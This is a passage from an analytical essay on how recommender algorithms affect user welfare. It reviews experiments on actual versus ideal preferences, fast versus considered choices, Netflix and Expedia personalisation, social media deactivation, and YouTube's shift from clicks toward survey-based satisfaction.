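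Both studies therefore describe the platform before X released its transformer-based ranker in January 2026. According to PPC Land, the new system still orders posts by predicted engagement, so the same problem could recur, but the gap may be quite different in size.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

Neither study shows what would happen if a recommender were designed to serve the other kind of preference. To find out, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first showed 898 people posts about 52 news articles, and asked how much they would actually want to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They then used these answers to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

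In the main experiment, 6,488 new people said how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now, and how likely they were to save it for later. The models used these answers to predict each person's actual and ideal preferences for ten other articles. Each person was randomly assigned to receive the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

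The two models sometimes picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for instance, and the actual model a story about a paternity scandal. Apart from the first and last rows, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
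| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The actual-preference recommender would have won an A/B test that counted only clicks, although its users felt less well off afterwards and were less inclined to return. However, they enjoyed their articles more, so the title's claim that ideal recommendations make users "better off" holds if welfare is measured by how well off users felt afterwards, but not if it is measured by enjoyment.

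The experiment also made everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. This avoids comparing two self-selected groups of readers, but on a real platform people who skip an article get nothing from it. If a score of 1 on the "better off" question means no benefit, and people who chose an article benefited as much as everyone else, the actual-preference recommender produces 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 points of benefit per recommendation and the ideal one produces 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16. The ideal recommender's advantage almost disappears on this measure, and on the question about time well spent the actual-preference recommender comes out ahead, with 1.49 points against 1.30.

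This calculation is rough, because people who choose an article probably get more from it than people who don't. However, Khambatta and colleagues found no significant difference between those two groups in the effects of ideal recommendations on these measures. The calculation also leaves out what people do when they decline a recommendation. Participants in the experiment expected to get a random article from the same ten, but outside it people might go to bed or open a gossip site. In the model by Anwar and colleagues, which recommendation is better can depend on that alternative.

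The gains may also be smaller in ordinary feeds, because the researchers chose the ten articles partly for their large gaps between actual and ideal preferences. But a company with more data could predict both kinds of preference more accurately than the models in the training study did. Those models' top pick was among a person's three favourites only a little more than half the time.

### Fast choices and slow ones

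If people's quick choices differ from their considered ones, a recommender that learns from quick choices should inherit more of the difference. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this idea with people's tendency to favour members of their own group. In their model, a post has a value $u$ to the user, and $g$ is 1 if it comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 otherwise. The probability of a click is

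$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{e^{u(1-bg)}}{1+e^{u(1-bg)}}$$

where $b$ is the bias, which is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose a post from an outsider has $u = 2$. If $b$ is 0.1, people click it 86% of the time, and if $b$ is 0.3, they click it 80% of the time. An insider's post with $u = 1.5$ gets clicks 82% of the time in either case. A ranker that learns from slow choices puts the outsider's post first, while one that learns from fast choices puts the insider's post first, although the user values it less.

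In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The strangers' names suggested different races and genders, but the researchers assigned them at random, so they carried no information about the films. In the rushed condition, people had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted in milliseconds. In the other condition, they had 15 minutes and a slower clock.

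People in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name attached to it suggested their own group. For people with plenty of time, the difference was 1.4 points, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. Films with own-group names ranked 2.7 places higher than other films under the first algorithm and about one place higher under the second.

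A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less clear result. The bias in people's choices was 0.5 points in the rushed condition and 0.8 points in the other, neither statistically significant. The algorithm trained on rushed choices still favoured own-group names more, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the other algorithm. Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm averages away random variation and so makes a faint bias easier to detect. That could explain why a bias appeared in the rankings, but it is odd that the larger one came from the rushed choices, which showed no sign of a larger bias. Agan (2025), in a registry entry also called *Automating Automaticity*, planned a bigger version with about 3,200 white men, some of whom would have only one minute, but the entry contains no results.

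The researchers also examined two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed learned from quick reactions to friends' posts, while People You May Know learned from decisions about whom to add as a friend, which users said they made more carefully. In the United States, 662 people rated how much they wanted to see posts near the top of their News Feed. Among posts with the same rating, those from friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than those from other friends. A study of 200 people in India found a gap of 1.11 places in favour of friends of the user's own religion (Hindu or Muslim). The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know in either country.

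For 104 of the American participants, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each person had reacted to or commented on. Friends of the same race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that people most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the ten they had engaged with. By this measure, the feed was closer to what people said they wanted than their own behaviour was.

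However, the two Facebook algorithms differ in what users rated as well as in how quickly users choose. For News Feed, people rated how much they wanted to see a post, but for People You May Know they rated how familiar they were with the person. Familiarity is a poor measure of wanting someone as a friend, so the absence of a gap for People You May Know is hard to interpret.

Agan and colleagues' results suggest that ranking by stated preferences would reduce favouritism by race or religion. On Twitter, however, this kind of ranking increased the share of political tweets from the reader's own side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly out of deliberate preference rather than as a quick reaction. If so, giving them more time to think would not necessarily make their feeds more balanced.

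### How reliable are stated preferences?

All these comparisons except the film experiments use what people say as a standard for judging what they do or see. Economists have often trusted behaviour more, because people's answers may not predict what they do, or may reflect what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who says they want less gossip and then clicks on it may have misreported what they want.

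Careless answers are a poor explanation for the lower ratings of the algorithm's political tweets. Random errors make two sets of tweets look more alike, so they would tend to shrink any difference in their ratings. Milli and colleagues also shuffled the tweets and excluded people who failed attention checks. Random errors matter more for the timeline built from those ratings, because its ten tweets will include some that people rated highly by accident. In Epstein and colleagues' study, people's stated values matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked, which would not happen if they had answered at random.

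Aspirational answers are a harder problem because they can bias all the results in the same direction. People may say they don't want angry political tweets because they think a sensible person wouldn't. But the timeline built from their answers kept about as many attacks on the other side as the algorithm's did, and people who were only trying to look respectable would probably have rejected those too. This suggests that many participants answered frankly, though there may still have been some embellishment.

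Khambatta and colleagues asked what people would "ideally" want to read, which encourages aspirational answers. They partly addressed this problem by having people judge the articles again after reading them. On average, readers of the ideal articles felt better off than readers of the other articles, whereas they might have been disappointed if the articles had merely sounded worthy. But someone who believes that finance tips are good for them may say so before and after reading, whether or not the tips help. The amounts people said they would pay do not settle this either, since nobody had to pay.

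Agan and colleagues took more care to hide what they were testing. They did not tell the Facebook users that the study concerned race, and when they asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. The researchers add that people who wanted to hide a bias would have had to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group. That claim seems too strong, since someone could rate every post by a friend of another race a little more generously.

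The film experiments avoid the problem by comparing one set of choices with another, so nobody had to describe their preferences. Researchers randomised who was in a hurry and which name appeared beside each film. Of all these designs, this one should most convince people who distrust surveys, but its results are among the least certain.

The wording of a question can change the answer even when people are sincere. Paul might truthfully say that he doesn't want more posts like the one about self-taught guitarists, that he is glad he replied to it, and that he would ideally spend less time on X. A platform that asked only whether he wanted more such posts would remove them, while one that asked only whether he was glad he replied might keep them.

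Disagreeing with a post is also different from not wanting to see it. Someone who cares little for tradition may still want to know what traditionalists think, or may enjoy arguing with them. Milli and colleagues asked people directly whether they wanted such tweets, so a reader could disagree with a tweet and still say yes. Epstein and colleagues inferred a mismatch from the values a post expresses, so their study cannot make this distinction. Epstein told 404 Media that many people probably want to see a diverse set of posts, and that this wish may not be among the 19 values. He also warned that feeds matched to people's values could become echo chambers.

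Paul's reply could therefore mean that he was glad of the argument, which a questionnaire about his values would not reveal. Asking him about that particular post would be better evidence, especially after the argument was over.

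## How the welfare effect of a recommender can be measured

A user's clicks, replies and survey answers can conflict, so measuring whether a recommender made them better off requires deciding which of these count. Economists usually count choices, because people know more about their own lives than an observer does. But the same user may choose a guitar lesson at eight in the evening and a clip of a feud at eleven, so a rule of respecting their choices doesn't settle which choice should count.

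### Which choices to respect

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose respecting choices wherever they agree with each other. They describe a decision by its set of options and its "ancillary condition". This condition covers anything about the situation that may affect the choice but that the evaluator treats as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the time of the decision or the way someone presents the options. On a video app, position on the screen and autoplay are natural candidates. They then define a relation $P^*$:

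$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if the person never chooses } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available}$$

Suppose Paul picks the lesson over the clip at eight and the reverse at eleven, but at both times would pick either over a reel of old adverts. Then $P^*$ ranks the lesson and the clip above the adverts, but not against each other. Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps. They prove that $P^*$ has no cycles, so any finite menu contains at least one option that $P^*$ ranks no other option above. They also show that no criterion can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice.

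If Paul's choices never depended on the ancillary condition and were otherwise consistent, $P^*$ would be the same as ordinary revealed preference. If they depended on it only slightly, the two would nearly agree. So it matters a great deal how often a change of layout or hour changes what people pick. The effect of layout can't be measured from a log in which every choice was made under the same layout.

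Bernheim and Rangel suggest closing some of the gaps by ignoring choices that people made while mistaken about their options. Someone may have overlooked most of the options, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly predicted what an option would lead to. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the nearest traffic comes from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that these visitors wanted a car to hit them.

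Paul's click on a misleading title is a similar mistake, since he thought he was choosing a video with a revelation in it. His click at eleven is harder to call a mistake because he knew what he would get. One person might trust his choice at eight because he was calm, while another might trust his choice at eleven because only then could he feel how much he wanted the clip. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle which one to trust. We could ask Paul, but he would have to answer at some particular time, and an answer given in advance would be another choice made before he felt that desire.

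In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel did discount some choices made under temptation. They cited neuroscientific evidence that repeated use of a drug makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction around cues associated with it. Discounting Paul's late clicks on the same grounds would require comparable evidence about feeds.

### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

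Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose if they had full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. This is close to what "considered preference" means. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this approach assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, and they see no good reason to believe that such an agent exists.

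In one of their examples, students who were given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups faced the same outcomes, a mug or some cash, so the difference looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They also imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if the cafeteria puts it at the front. SuperReasoner may be too, because he can use his intelligence and memory to work out what is in the cake, but not how much to want it. If his desire for cake still depends on where it is placed, removing every error of reasoning has not given him a consistent preference.

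Defenders of the approach reply that they don't need an inner agent. If someone cares about their health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets every binge, we have enough reason to say they would be better off without the binges. This reply works for Paul after his forty evenings of regret, but it doesn't establish what he should watch instead, or whether ten minutes of gossip would be fine.

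The objection is less serious for Bernheim and Rangel, who avoid assuming hidden preferences and let $P^*$ leave options unranked. Infante and colleagues call the unrefined criterion "rather unhelpful" for that reason. The objection is more serious for the two-self model, which assumes without argument that the reflective self is right.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If several companies sell identical electricity, a household that picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because everyone agrees that paying less for the same thing is better. Shopping involves many comparisons of this kind. Items in a feed, such as gossip and guitar lessons, have no prices to compare, which is one reason the evidence about online shops is firmer than the evidence about feeds.

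### Accuracy on past behaviour

The cheapest way to evaluate a recommender is to hide part of the log and test whether the system can predict it. If the top ten videos it would have shown Paul include three that he went on to click, its precision at ten is 30%. Another common measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), also takes account of order. If only one hidden click counts and the system ranks that video in position $r$, the score is

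$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

This gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and about 0.32 for eighth.

Uğurel and Yabe point out that such measures use behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. A system gets full marks for ranking the feud clip first if Paul clicked it, whatever he thought of it afterwards. It gets no credit for ranking the guitar lesson first if the old system never showed him the lesson.

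Accuracy is still some guide to welfare. In *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) retrained the ranking algorithm at Wayfair, an American online furniture shop where Zuber works, on only the last seven days of each shopper's browsing, to imitate a privacy rule in the Safari browser. The algorithm's accuracy fell by nearly half. In their model of how people search and buy, this reduced the average shopper's welfare from $25 to $18, a much smaller proportional fall than the fall in accuracy. Price-sensitive shoppers lost the most. Both systems were personalised, so the $7 difference is not the value of personalisation itself.

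### What an A/B test can add

A randomised test can show what a recommender causes people to do, rather than how well it predicts what they did under another system. But a test that counts only clicks or viewing time measures use, not welfare. In the two-self model, for example, visits get longer in exactly the same way whether users end up better or worse off.

From January 2020 to December 2021, Korganbekova and Zuber ran an experiment on 9 million Wayfair shoppers, randomly giving some of them rankings tailored to their browsing and the rest a list of bestsellers. Shoppers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Withholding recommendations from real people at scale raises ethical and commercial concerns, which is partly why Uğurel and Yabe tested their own welfare rules on simulated travellers.

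Returns are much better evidence of users' preferences than clicks, because shoppers decide whether to keep a chair after sitting on it but click after seeing only a photograph. By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, the decision to keep or return the chair is the one to trust, because the shopper is far less likely to be mistaken about the chair by then. If shoppers returned 10 of every 100 purchases when shown a bestseller list, they would return about 9 when shown personalised recommendations.

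The repeat purchases are harder to interpret. They may show that people were pleased with the first purchase, but those shoppers were still seeing personalised rankings when they came back. Returns are also an incomplete measure, because some people keep a disappointing lamp to avoid the nuisance of posting it back, and a shopper who is happy with a sofa may still wish they had spent less on furniture that year.

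The length of the test also matters. Korganbekova and Zuber mention a similar experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that lasted seven hours, which is too short for buyers to receive a product and decide whether they regret buying it.

### Consumer surplus in shops

Consumer surplus measures the gain in money. It is the most a person would have paid for something, minus the price, and some studies also subtract the cost of searching. If Paul would pay £300 for a guitar, finds one for £250 and would have paid £10 to avoid the hour of searching, his surplus after search costs is £40.

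Researchers can't observe the £300 directly, so they estimate it from how people respond to prices and other features. This requires separating the effect of a product's quality from the effect of its place on the page, which is possible when the order is randomised, as in the search-engine experiment. Comparing the effect of position with the effect of a price difference then shows roughly how much shoppers would pay to avoid scrolling.

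*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, a study by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, used a large randomised experiment at an online retailer to compare personalised rankings with a single bestseller list for everyone. Personalisation led people to search more and buy more. More searching could have meant people were struggling to find what they wanted, so the researchers estimated a model of search to see whether shoppers gained overall. Using this model, they found that the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profitable products, but that personalisation still increased consumer surplus substantially. They suggest that retailers may have good reason to serve shoppers well, because satisfied customers come back. Uğurel and Yabe note that the gains were unevenly distributed.

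This is good evidence that a commercial recommender can benefit its users even when it pursues profit. But estimates like this usually hold prices fixed, and sellers may change their prices once the ranking changes. Suppose a ranking that is the same for all users leads Paul to a hotel in town that is worth £100 to him and costs £70, so his surplus is £30. A personalised ranking finds him a hotel by the sea that is worth £120 to him and costs £80, which raises his surplus to £40. The seaside hotel's owner then notices that most of the people who now find the hotel are very keen to stay by the sea. The owner raises the price to £100, and Paul's surplus falls to £20.

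Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, estimated the size of this effect with data from the travel company Expedia. He used searches in which Expedia had ordered the hotels at random to train four ranking systems, each using more personal data than the last. He then simulated what travellers and hotels would do under each system. The results for personalisation were:

| | Change in consumer surplus, as a share of booking revenue | Approximate value for Expedia's 2013 bookings |
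|---|---|---|
| Hotels keep their old prices | +2.3% | +$0.9 billion |
| Hotels adjust their prices | −5% | −$2 billion |

With the most personalised system, hotels' profits rose by 4.9% and they sold 4.5% fewer rooms. Travellers lost almost twice as much as hotels gained. Each hotel charged everyone the same price for the same room and dates, but prices rose because hotels had less need to compete for people who might have gone elsewhere.

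Both rows are simulations, and the second depends on more assumptions than the first, because Kaye had to infer hotels' costs and their responses to a ranking Expedia had not used. The result is still a serious warning about A/B tests. If Expedia had shown the new ranking to 1% of its customers, hotels would have had little reason to change their prices, and the test would have shown a gain. On a free video app, the nearest equivalent to hotels changing their prices is creators adapting their titles and content to the ranking.

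### Viewing gains at Netflix

Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for each film, so sellers can't raise the price of a well-matched title. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates how much Netflix's recommender adds to viewing. The data cover about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025, when about 7,000 titles were available.

In the model, a title's appeal on a given day is the sum of its match with the user's tastes, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and chance. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the home page. The recommender does some random exploration, which helps separate the bonus from taste. The researchers checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix made certain kinds of title more prominent for five weeks. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles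 had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

The researchers then simulated replacing the recommender with simpler ones. Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of all titles' shares of viewing, which rises as viewing gathers on fewer titles:

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
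| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

The current system gets people to watch more than a popularity list does, and spreads their viewing over more titles. Moderately popular titles benefit most from good targeting, because almost everybody likes the biggest hits, and the most obscure titles may have too few potential viewers for the system to find those viewers.

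Netflix's recommender increases viewing partly by choosing which users see each recommendation. For a typical recommended title, the researchers compared the users to whom Netflix recommended it with an average user who did not get the recommendation. Of the difference in their chances of watching, 51.3% arose because the recommender had picked people who were already more likely to watch, and 41.9% because those people responded more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would. The remaining 6.8% was the effect of a recommendation on an average user.

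The 4% figure could be too high or too low. The researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, and a better version might have lost less. On the other hand, the model assumes that people would trust a worse recommender as much as the current one. Most of the researchers worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

The table is about viewing. As in the other Netflix study, what more viewing means for welfare depends on whether the bonus is a real benefit. In this kind of model, if $V_j$ is the appeal of title $j$ including its bonus, a user's expected benefit for the day is

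$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_j e^{V_j}\Big) = -\ln(1-E)$$

where $E$ is the chance of watching anything. If the bonus is a real benefit, then welfare always rises with engagement, because the model leaves no room for anything else.

Suppose Netflix has only one title, and on average it appeals to Paul exactly as much as doing something else. Without a recommendation, he watches it half the time and his expected benefit is 0.69 in the model's units. A recommendation with a bonus of 1 raises his chance of watching to 73%. If the bonus is real, perhaps because the recommendation tells him truthfully that he will like the film, his expected benefit rises to 1.31. If the bonus comes only from the size of the picture, we subtract it for the 73% of days when he watches. His expected benefit is then 1.31 − 0.73 = 0.58, less than without the recommendation. His viewing record would be the same in both cases.

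I think most of the bonus at Netflix is probably a real benefit, because finding one good film among 7,000 takes effort and the recommender is clearly good at matching titles to people. The Netflix study, the lower returns at Wayfair and the higher surplus in the retail experiment together show that personalisation brings measurable gains when people shop or choose a film.

### Paying people to leave

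A social network has no prices or returns, but researchers can put a price on it by asking people how much money they would want for giving it up.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, measured Facebook's welfare effect on American users before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100 to stay off Facebook for four weeks. The researchers then paid a random group to deactivate their accounts and compared them with people who had kept theirs. Deactivating freed about an hour a day, so $100 is about $3.60 per hour of Facebook given up.

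By that measure, Facebook is worth a lot to its users. But the people who left reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 SD. If well-being scores follow a bell curve, a random person who had left would report higher well-being than a random person who had stayed about 52.5% of the time. After the four weeks, the people who had left still used Facebook less than those who had stayed, and they wanted less money to give it up again.

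The two results partly concern different people. The well-being comparison covered only people who would leave Facebook for about $100 or less, and those who wanted $500 might have been miserable without it. The results also measure different things. People who left knew less about the news, and someone may reasonably pay to stay informed even if the news makes them gloomy. Still, people asked for less money to stay off Facebook after four weeks away, which suggests that some of them had overestimated how much they would miss it. If we trust choices more when people know the alternatives, the later price is the better measure of what Facebook is worth to them.

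Reported well-being also has problems as a measure. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgements of their life satisfaction depend on what they are thinking about, and people who have just spent a month off Facebook for a study are likely to be thinking about Facebook. Participants also knew which group they were in. Allcott and colleagues reduced one of these problems in a much larger pair of experiments, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by having the comparison group leave too, but for only one week. People who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election scored 0.060 SD higher than the comparison group on an index of emotional state, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD higher, so the benefit of leaving seems to be real but small.

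### Limits, habits and self-control

Paying people to leave an app for a month measures how much they value that month of use, but not whether they use the app more than they would like. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested this with about 2,000 American smartphone users, giving some of them an app to set daily time limits on their own future use. A person with perfect self-control would gain nothing from such limits, yet people who had the app cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%.

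Other participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over about three weeks. They continued to use the apps less for weeks after the payments stopped, which indicates that use is partly a habit. Habit makes lapses of self-control more harmful, because an extra half hour tonight also makes Paul more likely to open the app tomorrow. Combining these results in a model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If Paul spends 100 minutes a day on social media, he would spend about 69 without these problems.

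That estimate gives what people want when they set a limit priority over what they want later, when they are tempted to break it. Infante and colleagues would ask what justifies that priority. The experiment offers a partial justification, because people kept using limits they could have dropped, even after experiencing both setting a limit and wanting to break it. But the 31% doesn't measure harm, since some of those 31 minutes in every 100 may have been pleasant and some of the 69 planned minutes may have been a waste of time.

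### When everyone else is on the platform

Paul might stay on an app he wishes did not exist because his friends arrange their evenings on it. He would miss the invitations if he left alone, but if they all left, they would arrange their evenings some other way.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students about both situations. The figures are averages for four weeks off each platform:

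| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

The first row implies that both platforms benefit their users, while the second implies that the average user would be better off without them. Both can be true, even if users have full self-control, because leaving alone is different from everyone leaving together. The $59 partly measures the harm of being left out, which exists only because other people use TikTok.

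The participants were students, whose social lives may depend on these platforms more than most people's do. People can also imagine missing out on a platform more easily than they can imagine how a whole campus would behave without it. Even so, the result exposes a weakness in every experiment that changes one person's access but not their friends', including the deactivation studies and nearly all A/B tests. To detect such a trap, researchers would have to run the experiment on whole groups of friends at once.

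### The ranking or the platform?

The studies of leaving and of time limits measure the effect of Facebook, Instagram or TikTok as a whole, including messages, friends' photographs and event invitations, so they don't isolate the effect of the recommender. Suppose messages from his friends are worth £15 a month to Paul, and the ranking of his feed makes him £5 a month worse off. He would want £10 a month to leave, so the platform would look beneficial and the study wouldn't reveal the harm from the ranking. Conversely, a good ranking might be the best feature of a platform that people would still prefer to abolish.

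To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only how it selects posts. The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues did this, and neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off had a significant effect on reported well-being. However, the experiment could have missed a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% level, a simple experiment needs about $15.7/d^2$ people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.09 SD, the size of the effect of leaving Facebook altogether, would take about 1,900 people per group. If the ranking accounted for a third of that effect, detecting its share would take about 17,400 per group. The comparison for turning the algorithm on had only about 1,200 people in total. With 600 in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 SD or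 more, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower that threshold somewhat.

A payment experiment might be more sensitive. Researchers could have people use two rankings for a month each, then ask how much they would need to be paid to give up the one they preferred for another month. Participants would know both options and would keep their friends and messages either way. Repeating the question in the morning and late at night would show whether the answer depends on when people choose. If Paul preferred the same ranking at both times, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion could rank the two without anyone having to decide which of his choices reflected his real preference.

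## Training recommenders on survey answers

A company could choose between two rankings by asking people to put a price on each, but a recommender needs a score for every item it might show. Some platforms therefore train models to predict how a user would answer a survey question about an item, and use the prediction as one input to the ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Staff from five of them said their platforms already used surveys about individual items.

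### From a few answers to a score for every video

The platform picks a small random sample of viewings and asks each viewer one question about the video they have just seen. Random sampling helps because a small share of users often produces most of the likes and comments, so those signals mainly reflect that group.

Survey answers are scarce. The Chinese video app Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a response (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*), which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views. Kuaishou asks only after the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This gives people something to judge, but it leaves out everyone who swiped away at once, so the model learns little about videos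 that put people off immediately.

Next, the platform corrects for who answers. At Google, users responded to about 2% of surveys, and response rates were higher for items with higher ratings, as Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020). Their remedy was inverse propensity weighting, with each answer divided by the probability that such a user would respond. Suppose an app surveys two groups about a video:

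| | Frequent users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers | 300 | 100 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 240 | 40 |

Of the 400 survey answers, 280 are "satisfied", or 70%. But 3% of frequent users answer the survey, compared with 1% of occasional users, so each frequent user's answer should count for 1/0.03 ≈ 33 people and each occasional user's answer for 1/0.01 = 100. The 240 "satisfied" answers from frequent users then represent 8,000 people, and the 40 from occasional users represent 4,000. The weighted share is 12,000 of 20,000 users, or 60%.

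The correction works only for differences that the company can observe. Suppose 2% of satisfied occasional users answer the survey, but only 0.75% of other occasional users do. The same 40 satisfied answers and 60 others then come from 2,000 satisfied users and 8,000 others, so the true satisfied share is 20% instead of 40%. The weighting can't correct this, because it gives every occasional user the same weight.

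Google's version trained one neural network to predict both the rating and the chance of a response, and capped the weights so that a few answers from users unlikely to respond would not dominate training. In a live test, dissatisfying experiences fell overall. They fell most among users who rarely answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most. *USM* (2024) describes another bias-corrected survey model, which reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% after launch. Those results are reassuring because reports and dislikes are measured separately from the survey.

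The platform then trains a model to predict the answer for every user and item, and adds the prediction to the value formula:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a P(a \mid u,i) + w_s\,P(\text{satisfied} \mid u,i)$$

If the platform trained one large model on clicks and answers together, the clicks would outweigh the answers. Kuaishou's engineers trained a small, separate set of parameters on the answers, then used a technique from chatbot training to adjust the main ranking towards videos that people had called satisfying.

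These predictions can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, the tenth of videos with the highest predictions would get answers only 0.35 standard deviations above average. A video from that group would please a viewer more than a random one about 60% of the time. That gain is small for one video, but it can add up over the hundreds a viewer may see in a week. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics.

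Li and colleagues checked whether their survey was valid by comparing the answers with behaviour. People who said they were satisfied with a video engaged with it more than average, and dissatisfied people engaged less. This suggests that people weren't answering at random. But it can't show that the survey corrects the faults of engagement as a measure, because the most valuable answers would be those that disagree with engagement.

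### YouTube's move from clicks to satisfaction

YouTube's history shows why a company might train its recommender on survey answers. A YouTube post from September 2021 describes a viewer looking for highlights of a 2011 Wimbledon match. The viewer clicks on a promising title, finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match, and clicks through several similar videos before finding any tennis. The recommenderTreated each click as a point in favour of the video clicked.

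In 2012, YouTube added watch time to its recommendations, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube said at the time that it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, but in the two-self model people can watch for longer without being happier. YouTube also said that more viewing would bring its partners more revenue.

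Engineers at YouTube also came to doubt that inference. One of them, Jim McFadden, watched a speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and thought it was particularly good, but found nothing in YouTube's data that recorded how much he liked it. He told Reuters this for a 2017 story carried by Arab News. He also worried that too many people felt they had wasted their evenings on sports highlights and make-up tutorials.

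A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommendation algorithm changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". According to Reuters, YouTube introduced the survey-based feature in January 2017. By then it was surveying nearly 10% of its users, and one version of the survey used a scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". YouTube put less weight on thumbs up and thumbs down because people used those buttons for different reasons. Reuters reported that YouTube's chief goal was still to maximise viewing time.

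The 2021 post describes "valued watchtime", a measure that combines the two. It counts only the time viewers spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. If Paul watches 40 minutes of gossip that he rates two stars and a 20-minute guitar lesson that he rates five, only the 20 minutes count. A model predicts ratings for people who don't answer the survey, and YouTube holds back some real answers to test the model. The measure corrects much of what is wrong with raw watch time, but it still rewards length. A padded 40-minute lesson rated four stars counts four times as much as a concise ten-minute lesson rated five.

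Viewers can also report satisfaction with videos that misinform them. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, told Reuters that he would love the satisfaction measure to push down videos claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, but that people report satisfaction with all sorts of things. YouTube therefore uses human evaluators' judgements to override satisfaction on subjects such as news and medicine.

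YouTube still uses surveys, which a current help page lists as a way to understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". Another YouTube page names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the algorithm's two goals. Neither page gives the weight of a predicted survey answer, so outsiders can't tell how often these predictions change what people see. Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* quotes YouTube as saying that it maximises long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back to YouTube". In this explanation, satisfaction and retention go together, and satisfaction may be a means to retention.

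### Meta's interest survey and what "precision" means

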